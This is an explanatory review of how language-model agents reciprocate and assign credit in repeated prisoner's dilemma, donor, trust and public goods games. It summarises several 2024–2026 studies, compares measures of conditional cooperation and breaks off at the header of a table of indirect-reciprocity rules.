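# Reciprocity and Credit Among Language-Model Agents in Repeated Games

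## Repeated games and the two meanings of credit assignment

Reciprocity means returning help for help. Biologists and social scientists have long studied it with small games in which each player picks an action and everyone's actions together determine what each player earns. In the last few years, researchers have put language models into the same games because these models may soon buy, negotiate and divide work with one another on behalf of people and companies. Much of this research bears on whether an agent recognises and repays another agent's help when that help has raised its payoff, and whether anyone has to ask it to.

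An agent in these experiments is a language model plus a prompt. A program sends the model the prompt, which contains the rules, the payoffs and a record of earlier rounds, and the model responds with an action in text. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a prompt of about fifteen short lines. It describes an interaction with another agent over several rounds, lists the points for each combination of the two agents' choices, L or R, and gives both agents' choices and points from the previous round. It ends with an instruction to answer with one letter and no explanation. The prompt never uses the words "cooperate" or "defect", because Pal and colleagues wanted to avoid the game's usual wording.

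An agent of this kind has no other memory of its partner, so it cannot take into account anything the record leaves out. Pal and colleagues used this to test models without playing a game. They wrote each possible previous round into the prompt and asked every model fifty times what it would do next.

Other researchers run whole episodes, from the first round of a game to the last. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed each agent the last three rounds and asked it for a probability for each action. Their program then drew the move from those probabilities, because language models are poor at acting randomly even when their strategy calls for it.

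### Four games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | agent 0, partner 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, partner 0 | 1 each |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) adds a second condition to the definition, that mutual cooperation must also earn more than taking turns exploiting each other. It does here, since taking turns averages 1.5 points.

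In the table, each agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and raises its partner's payoff by 2, whatever the partner does. A cooperating agent is therefore a helper, meaning an agent whose action raised another agent's payoff.

The donor game isolates that act. In Nowak and Sigmund's version (1998, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*), one player may give up an amount c so that another receives a larger benefit b, and the recipient makes no move. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave language-model agents 10 units each and doubled whatever a donor handed over. A donor who gives 4 units in the first round keeps 6, and the recipient goes from 10 to 18. The pair holds 24 units instead of 20, but the donor is worse off unless somebody gives to it later.

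Tewolde and colleagues used a variant of the trust game in which an investor has already entrusted $1 to a trustee and decides whether to add another $4. The trustee's business multiplies the money by four, and the trustee either splits the result equally or keeps it all, without seeing whether the investor added the $4. If the investor adds the money and the trustee shares, both end with $10. If the investor adds it and the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets nothing and the trustee gets $20. An investor who expects the trustee to keep everything holds back the $4, and the trustee ends with the $4 made from the original $1.

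In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version of the public goods game, each player holds one point and either keeps it or puts it in a common pool. The pool grows by half, and all three players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed point returns 0.5 to every player, including the one who gave it up. If all three contribute, each earns 1.5. A player who keeps the point while the other two contribute earns 2, and a lone contributor earns 0.5.

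If players meet only once, a self-interested player will defect in all of these games. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The models mostly defected. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma they averaged 1.10 points, barely above the 1 point each player gets when both defect, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time.

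### Direct reciprocity, tit-for-tat and grim trigger

The problem changes when the same individuals meet repeatedly. Trivers (1971), in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, modelled how natural selection could favour help that puts the helper at an immediate disadvantage, provided that selection also works against cheaters, who take help and return none. He applied the model to cleaning symbioses, birds' warning cries and humans, and treated gratitude, trust and suspicion as part of the psychological system that regulates such exchanges in humans. Helping a partner because that partner helped you is now called direct reciprocity.

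Axelrod turned the idea into a computer tournament, inviting game theorists to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The simplest of the fourteen entries, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with sixty-two entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

Grim trigger is harsher. It cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on it defects for the rest of the game. Pal and colleagues write both rules as a choice for the first round and a choice after each possible outcome of the previous one:

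| Situation | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| First round | cooperate | cooperate |
| Both cooperated | cooperate | cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | defect | defect |
| Only the agent itself defected | cooperate | defect |
| Both defected | defect | defect |

The rules differ in one row, which determines whether cooperation can resume after a defection. A partner that defects once can get tit-for-tat to cooperate again by cooperating for a round, but grim trigger keeps defecting whatever the partner does.

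### The chance of another round

Neither rule gives a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate if both sides know when the game ends. In the last round, neither side's choice can affect later play, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before. Axelrod describes how the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round, back to the first move.

The language models Pal and colleagues tested did not seem to reason this way. In games of exactly ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated throughout. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round. Defecting in a known last round earns more points whatever the partner does, so the other four models missed a point or two by cooperating.

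Theorists avoid the unravelling by not fixing the number of rounds in advance. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. A δ of 0.8 gives five rounds on average. Some papers instead report the chance of stopping, which is 1 − δ. Pal and colleagues call it w.

How large must δ be for cooperation to pay? Take the payoffs in the table above and a partner who plays grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 in every round, and weighting each round by the chance that it happens gives

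2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now earns 3 once. Its partner then defects in every later round, and the best the agent can do is defect as well and collect 1 each time:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperation earns 10 points and defection earns 7. At δ = 0.4, defection earns more, about 3.7 points against 3.3. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold with these payoffs. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and then 2, so defecting gains nothing when 2 + 2δ ≥ 3.

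At or above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general version that holds, when δ is high enough, for any game with an outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. This does not rule out bad outcomes, since two agents that defect in every round are also in equilibrium at any δ. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that a language model will recognise it, choose it or carry it out correctly.

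In practice repetition helped a good deal. With a stated 80% chance of a further round, the six models of Tewolde and colleagues averaged 1.77 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, against 1.10 in the single-round game. (The researchers did not let chance end the games. They ran fifteen rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight in the score, which removes the noise of some episodes stopping early.)

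It is less clear whether the agents respond to δ itself. Tewolde and colleagues varied it between 0.7 and 0.9 and saw little change under repetition, but all of those values lie above 1/2, where the calculation gives no reason for cooperation to stop. Pal and colleagues tested a wider range, with stopping probabilities from 0.01 to 0.5 (δ from 0.99 down to 0.5). Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers at every value. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round 49 times out of 50 at the lowest stopping probability and 10 times out of 50 at the highest. The payoffs in Pal and colleagues' study were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one side defects, which also put the grim-trigger threshold at exactly 1/2. They tested no value of δ below that threshold, so a model that ignored δ would have looked much the same as one that had calculated the threshold.

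### Indirect reciprocity

Nowak and Sigmund describe indirect reciprocity as a system in which donors help those who have helped others and expect their return from a third party. The same two individuals need never meet again. Vallinder and Hughes distinguish this from "paying it forward", where an individual who has received help passes help on to someone new. Here, indirect reciprocity refers only to helping an agent because it helped others.

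In Nowak and Sigmund's model, every player has a public image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. In one simulation, a hundred players had an average of 2.5 encounters per generation, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations every player had k = 0, the strictest rule that still helps newcomers. This did not last when Nowak and Sigmund added random mutation. Players who helped everyone became more common, defectors then exploited them, and cooperation kept collapsing and recovering.

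For cooperation to hold in this model, the probability q of knowing the recipient's score must exceed c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. The condition on δ has the same form. In the prisoner's dilemma above, c is 1 and b is 2, so c/b is 1/2, the same value the grim-trigger calculation produced. Indirect reciprocity needs a high enough chance that the next partner knows what you did, whereas direct reciprocity needs a high enough chance of meeting the same partner again.

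Experimenters can separate direct from indirect reciprocity by controlling who meets whom. Vallinder and Hughes arranged their donor game so that no agent ever met a previous partner, which rules out direct reciprocity, and gave each donor information about the recipient's past behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues compared the two forms using the same games and models. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.41 points when they had a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent history, compared with 1.77 with a fixed partner. Also showing them the histories of the partner's former partners lowered the average slightly, to 1.36. In theory the extra history should help, since it lets an agent distinguish a player who defected out of greed from one who was punishing a defector. But it also makes the prompt much longer and more complicated, which may fully explain the drop.

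### Credit assignment in training and between agents

"Credit assignment" has a settled meaning in machine learning that differs from the one needed here. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that actions followed by reward become more likely. The reward often comes late and goes to a whole team. Suppose three agents exchange forty messages, solve a task and receive one point between them. The training algorithm has to divide that point among the agents, and among the steps each one took, to determine which behaviour to strengthen. It uses the resulting numbers to update the parameters and need not show them to the agents.

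Between agents in a game, giving credit means naming, rating or rewarding another agent for its help. The agent does this through its output during an episode, and the model's parameters do not change. For example, an agent gives credit when it writes "Player 2's contribution raised my payoff" or, if the game allows transfers, when it sends Player 2 a point in return.

Both meanings of credit assignment depend on who caused a gain. The natural test is to remove one action and see what changes. An agent that earned 2 points from mutual cooperation would have earned 0 if its partner had defected, so it owes its partner 2 points. In the public goods game with three contributors, each of the other two accounts for 0.5 of an agent's 1.5 points. The subtraction is harder when a gain requires several helpers at once. Researchers in both fields then use tools such as the Shapley value, which averages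 what a participant adds over all the orders in which the group could have formed.

Dividing reward correctly in training does not make agents acknowledge one another, though, and an agent can thank a partner whose action changed nothing. To give credit, an agent also needs information that it may lack even when the training algorithm has it. Axelrod assumed that players can recognise each other and remember their past dealings. Whether a language model can do so depends on what the experimenter puts in the record. Tewolde and colleagues listed every player's action by name in their three-player games. If they had given only the size of the pool, an agent would often have known that somebody helped without knowing who.

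Returning cooperation is also not the same as giving credit. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the agents' written reasoning into fifteen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was among the most common. Reciprocity, meaning rewarding a cooperative partner or punishing an uncooperative one, appeared occasionally when partners stayed the same, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash. It did not appear when partners changed. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but these results suggest that agents can cooperate with a helper for many rounds while giving little thought to the help.

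## Telling reciprocity apart from unconditional cooperation

An agent that cooperates in every round may be repaying its partner, or it may cooperate with anybody. Both kinds of agent behave identically as long as the partner cooperates, so the cooperation rate alone cannot distinguish them. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a clear example among models from 2023. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both cooperated in every round. Against a program that always defected, GPT-4 cooperated once, while Llama 2 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned nothing.

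Tit-for-tat and always cooperating differ only in what they do after a partner defects. An experiment in which nobody defects therefore cannot separate them, however many rounds it has. Games between language models often have no defections. When Pal and colleagues told five models that their game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated in every round. The same models gave quite different answers when asked what they would do after a defection.

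### Measuring the response to a partner

The basic measure is how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, minus how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1. An agent that always cooperates scores 0, and so does one that always defects or tosses a coin. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses these two rates to sort models into six types. To count as a strict reciprocator, a model must cooperate at least 60% of the time after cooperation and at most 10% of the time after defection. Another type reverses tit-for-tat, cooperating more after defection than after cooperation.

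A second comparison replaces the defector with a stranger. It takes the cooperation rate after a partner's cooperation and subtracts the rate towards a partner with no history. Suppose three agents each play 100 rounds in which they know their partner's last move, plus 50 rounds against strangers. All the counts in this table are invented:

| Invented counts | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
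| Cooperated after partner cooperated | 72 of 90 (80%) | 80 of 90 (89%) | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Cooperated after partner defected | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Cooperated with a stranger | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| After cooperation minus after defection | 0 points | 89 points | 44 points |
| After cooperation minus stranger | 0 points | −1 point | 44 points |

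All three agents cooperate in 80 of the 100 rounds with a known partner. Agent A pays no attention to what its partner did. Agent B stops cooperating when its partner defects, but it treats a partner who has just helped no better than a stranger. Agent C cooperates 40% of the time with strangers and defectors alike, and more than twice as often with a partner who has helped. B has the largest gap between cooperation and defection, yet only C gives anything extra in return for help. (With just ten rounds after a defection, a 95% confidence interval around B's 0% would reach to about 30%.)

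The comparison with strangers fails when an agent already cooperates with every stranger. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so it cannot cooperate more with a helper than with a stranger, and it scores 0. A score of 0 is evidence against reciprocity only if the agent's rate of cooperation with strangers is well below 100%.

Neither comparison accounts for the agent's own last move. In a long game the two players' moves are often correlated, so an agent that merely repeats itself can seem to be following its partner. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing social behaviour in language-model agents, addresses this by using only rounds right after the agent itself cooperated. Its conditional cooperation drop is the agent's cooperation rate after both players cooperated minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. *SODE* also compares whole episodes,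 subtracting an agent's cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 on both measures.

Researchers can also compare cooperation between fixed and shuffled partners. An agent that cooperates because the same partner can repay it later should cooperate less when partners are shuffled. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation rate fell from 56.1% with fixed partners to 28.5% with shuffled ones, but most of the language models showed no similar drop. Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, so its cooperation is poor evidence of reciprocity.

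### What five models did after a defection

To make up for the shortage of defections, Pal and colleagues wrote past rounds into the prompt. They inferred each model's strategy from the fifty answers it gave for the first round and for each possible previous round, rather than asking it to write one out. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

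All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. In the first round Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times out of 50 and the others every time. The differences appeared in the remaining situations:

| Times cooperated, out of 50 | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 21 | win-stay, lose-shift |
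| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | most or all | between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats the agent's last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and changes it otherwise. Forgiver does the same, except that it returns to cooperation after exploiting its partner. A Forgiver that is exploited therefore defects once and then cooperates again. Generous tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move but sometimes cooperates after the partner defects.

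Llama scores 0.74 on the conditional cooperation drop, and the other four models score the maximum of 1. By this measure all five reciprocate, because after they cooperated, their next move depended on whether their partner had cooperated too.

The case where only the agent defected is a closer test of whether it repays help, because the partner has raised the agent's payoff and received nothing. GPT-4o never cooperated in return. Claude cooperated all fifty times, but it did the same after mutual defection, so the partner's help made no difference. Only Llama cooperated clearly more often with a partner who had helped (49 times) than with one who had defected (28 times). Gemini cooperated once with a partner who had helped and 21 times with one who had defected. A model can therefore look fully reciprocal after its own cooperation and still not repay a partner it has just exploited.

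These counts are also less reliable than they seem. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's output nearly deterministic, so fifty identical answers show only that the model is consistent on one prompt. Rewording the prompt can change the answers. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the researchers replaced "several rounds" with a sentence giving the chance of stopping.

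### Partners, rivals and the equilibrium test

Reciprocity protects an agent as well as rewarding its partner, and Pal and colleagues tested this formally. In their test, a strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. Always cooperating fails because two unconditional cooperators earn 3 points a round each, while a constant defector would earn 5 against either of them. They call a strategy a partner if it passes the test and cooperates fully with its copy. A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent. Always defecting is the simplest rival.

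If the game never ends, all five inferred strategies are partners. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama still are. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, fails because it alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector, who therefore earns 5, then 1, then 5 again. That averages 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes before the 1, and any chance of stopping makes earlier points worth more. At a continuation probability of 0.99, each pair of rounds is worth 5 + 0.99 = 5.99 to the defector and 3 + 2.97 = 5.97 to a cooperator. At 0.5, the gap is much wider, 5.5 against 4.5, and Claude still used Forgiver.

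As Pal and colleagues raised the stopping probability through four values from 0.01 to 0.5, Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation and to continue it. GPT-5 became less likely to cooperate after exploiting its partner or after mutual defection. Theory predicts changes in this direction, yet neither model produced an equilibrium strategy at any value. Llama passed the equilibrium test without adjusting to the stopping probability, because it played grim trigger at all four values and this was a partner strategy each time. GPT-4o's strategy was a partner at every value except 0.5. The equilibrium test describes a strategy's properties, so it gives little indication of whether the model understands why the strategy works.

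Payoffs had a more regular effect. Pal and colleagues ran eleven further experiments in which they raised x, the number of points a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, and mutual defection gave each x. A player who exploited a cooperator got 10 + x, and the cooperator got 0, so defecting gained x points whatever the partner did. Claude kept to Forgiver until x reached 10, when it switched to tit-for-tat. GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger, and Gemini moved from win-stay, lose-shift to a version of grim trigger that is wary in the first round. GPT-5 began as a Forgiver and ended close to always defecting. Llama cooperated unconditionally when x was 0. At higher values of x, it still opened with cooperation and continued it, but it cooperated less after mutual defection, though the decline was not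 steady.

Most of the strategies were partners only when x was 5 or less. Against Forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift, a constant defector earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds. Its average of 5 + x exceeds the 10 points from mutual cooperation once x is above 5, so these two strategies stop being partners at that point. Grim trigger does not have this weakness, and GPT-4o's strategy remained a partner for most values of x.

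A single extra sentence in the prompt could remove the reciprocity. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models defected whatever the partner did, apart from some hesitation by GPT-5 and Llama in the first round. When told "Be a saint", four of them cooperated whatever the partner did, and Llama used Forgiver. The cooperative instruction raises the cooperation rate but reduces the difference between conditional rates to zero, so an experimenter who adds a line encouraging kindness may get more cooperation and less reciprocity.

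Forgiver, the strategy inferred for Claude, did well in tournaments despite failing the equilibrium test. Pal and colleagues entered the five inferred strategies in fifteen round-robin tournaments, one for each experiment with a neutral prompt and prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Forgiver won twelve, or eleven when strategies did not play copies of themselves. However, its opponents all usually cooperate, and another strategy could have won in a population with more defectors.

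### Generous and extortionate partners

Jung and colleagues had five small open models play full episodes against programmed partners. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B are standard instruction-tuned models, while Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think write out their reasoning before answering. Each model played fifty episodes of thirty rounds against each of four partners, making 6,000 decisions in total. The payoffs were the same 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

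The partners were programs that cooperate with a fixed probability after each outcome. Two were extortionate and two generous, each in a mild and a strong version. The strong versions behaved as follows:

| Previous round | Extortionate partner cooperates | Generous partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the agent defected | 0% | 18% |
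| Only the partner defected | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

The generous partner always returns cooperation and sometimes overlooks a defection. The extortionate partner returns cooperation only some of the time and never cooperates after the agent defects. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in every round with the generous partners and, by calculation from the probabilities of both versions, in about 11% of rounds with the extortionate ones. It would score about 0.89 on the generous-minus-extortionate measure, which gives a standard for the models' results:

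| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more with partners who exploited it than with those who helped it. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and say it is typical of instruction-tuned models but not reasoning models. Two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models are weak evidence for that claim, and Olmo, a reasoning model, scored lower on both measures than Gemma, an instruction-tuned one.

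Qwen's two scores suggest a different problem. It nearly always stopped cooperating after a partner exploited it, but it also failed to keep cooperating with generous partners. Its written reasoning suggests why. Qwen calculated that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more, so it defected. This calculation mistakenly treats p as fixed. With the strongly generous partner, p is 100% after the agent cooperates and 18% or 36% after it defects, so in the long run constant defection earns about 2.2 points a round, while constant cooperation earns 3.

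Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the game, without mentioning the partner or any duty to repay. Qwen's generous-minus-extortionate score rose from 0.53 to 0.80. The gain came from sustained cooperation with generous partners, while its response to exploitation hardly changed. A summary table in *SODE* makes the effect look larger than it was by comparing the 0.80 with 0.29, the average of all three reasoning models without the reminder. The same reminder did little for Llama. With only one model of each kind, it is unclear whether the contrast would hold for others, but Qwen's result shows that an agent may fail to return help because it looks only one round ahead.

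*SODE* also tested the models in single rounds with strangers, where the prompt displayed each stranger's reputation score. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more with high scorers than with low scorers, and the reasoning models 53 points more. Llama and Gemma could evidently use a summary of a partner's conduct, even though they barely adjusted when the same kind of information came as a list of moves in their own game.

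In the other experiment, Jung and colleagues put five copies of one model in a group, where every pair played ten rounds. When they instructed two of the copies to keep cooperating, the other three cooperated 9 points more than in a group without such helpers if they were reasoning models, but 10 points less if they were instruction-tuned models, so more help from others does not reliably produce more help in return.

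### Does a longer memory help agents repay help?

Tit-for-tat requires memory of only the previous round. A longer record could help an agent recognise a partner who usually helps and overlook an occasional defection, but it could also remind the agent of an old defection long after the partner has resumed cooperating.

When Pal and colleagues put the last two rounds in the prompt instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 began to defect after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. The other four models still cooperated in that situation. GPT-5 was willing to cooperate with a partner who had just exploited it if GPT-5 had exploited that partner a round earlier, as though treating the defection as a fair response.

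*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer records, using seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a claim, and low claims undercut high ones. All the players in a game were copies of the same model. The prompt asked them to aim for long-term reward, reason step by step and expect another round with 99% probability. Games ran for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times.

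Some of the results were dramatic:

| Cooperation rate by rounds visible | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A short record of past rounds usually raised cooperation a great deal, but a long one often undid the gain. Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 model-game combinations as damaged by longer memory. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or above. The 18 include some small declines, such as Mistral-7B's fall from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game. The averages are also unstable, because a few early moves could decide a whole episode. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points across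 runs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, too, a high cooperation rate is little help in telling reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round when they could see at least one past round. Their partners almost never defected, so these games provide almost no evidence of how the models would have responded to a defection.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the history itself was reducing cooperation in the trust game. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and the recovery shrank as they restored more of the real record. This is good evidence that the agents respond to what the record contains, but weaker evidence that they repay help, because the invented rounds showed both the agent and its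 partner cooperating. An agent that continues its own past pattern would recover in the same way. A record in which only the partner had cooperated would separate these explanations.

The clearest sign that long memory preserves grievances comes from games between agents with different memory lengths. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two past rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the long-memory Llama-4-Scout agent cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner. In a public goods game with one short-memory agent and two long-memory agents, the short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 33 points more than the other two. The long-memory agents received more cooperation than they gave.

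"Grievance" may still be the wrong word for what these agents express. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that talk of betrayal and risk stayed roughly constant as the record grew, while talk of trust and sustained benefit declined, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced cooperation in many settings. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of rounds in the trust game when it reasoned first, and in every round when it gave only its decision. That is the largest gap they found for this model in any of the four games, so it doesn't show the usual size of the effect.

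Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which the training examples did not include. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the action chosen, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to value future rounds or simply to cooperate. Games between two copies that always cooperate cannot distinguish these explanations. The obvious test would be to pair the model with a partner that defects.

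On this evidence, once some defections have occurred, a long record does more to preserve them than to help agents repay a usually helpful partner. It does no such harm if the record contains no defections. The effect also depends on the model and the range of record lengths compared. Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the number of past rounds shown made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners.

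### Earlier models, prompt wording and newer models

The models of 2023 and 2024 already ranged from harsh retaliation to near-unconditional cooperation. When Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the next nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When they told it in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again. When they instead told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most points against such a partner but does not return the partner's cooperation.

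Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They ran 100 games of 100 rounds for each condition. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated nearly 100% of the time. Llama 2 changed from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating as the partner's rate passed 60 to 70%. GPT-3.5 responded more gradually. The partners' moves did not depend on the agent's, so cooperating could not make them cooperate more later, and constant defection would have earned the most. It is therefore hard to explain as payoff-seeking that the models cooperated more with more cooperative partners.

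In one of these models, memory had the opposite of its later effect. When Llama 2 played a constant defector and its prompt included the whole game, it first defected, then drifted back to full cooperation after about fifty rounds. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved the same whether they saw the whole game or only the last ten rounds.

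The most striking effect of prompt wording comes from Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, with no later rounds. A second mover who cooperates after cooperation is repaying help at its own expense. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its choice in each case, in fifty sessions with six sets of payoffs, once with instructions written for human participants and once with a version adapted for a machine. They compared the answers with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger:

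| Second mover's cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions for humans | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, adapted instructions | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Human participants | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| o3-mini, adapted instructions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini, adapted instructions | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The same version of GPT-4o cooperated unconditionally under one set of instructions and reciprocated almost perfectly under the other. How often it cooperated after a cooperative first move barely changed, so the difference would not have shown up in an experiment where first movers always cooperated. People cooperated far less than GPT-4o, but their choices did depend on whether the first mover had cooperated. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never returned a first mover's cooperation, which is how a purely self-interested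 player would behave when no further round can follow.

Newer models do not all follow one pattern. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* finds that models across providers and generations have grown alike in competitive play but not in cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.2, found that agents defected at rates of 80 to 100% against players who had defected in the last round, but cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no history. Like the invented Agent B, these agents punished defection but did not reward cooperation.

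## Rewarding agents for help they gave to others

To reciprocate with its own partner, an agent only has to track what happened to itself. To reward help given to others, it needs a record or report of events it took no part in and a way to judge them. It must also be willing to act on that judgement, which usually means giving up points to a stranger who will never return them. An agent can have the record and still lack this willingness. Tewolde and colleagues' agents, for example, cooperated less with last round's cooperators than with strangers.

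### When an agent refuses to help a free-rider

Suppose agent F has refused to help everyone it has met. Agent P, which has always helped, meets F and refuses to help it. In the next round agent D must decide whether to help P. Under image scoring, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, P's score drops by one, just as it would if P had refused a generous agent. P would have kept its good standing by helping F.

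Agents that help everyone, including F, therefore have better scores than agents that withhold help from free-riders. Vallinder and Hughes call these indiscriminate helpers second-order free riders, because they leave the punishing to others. As long as everybody cooperates, they earn as much as the agents that follow the rule, so nothing stops them from becoming common. The collapses in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations began this way.

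The remedy is a rule that also considers whom the agent refused. Theorists usually compare four rules, which all agree about how to treat recipients in good standing and disagree about the rest:

| Rule | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent | Cooperation in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
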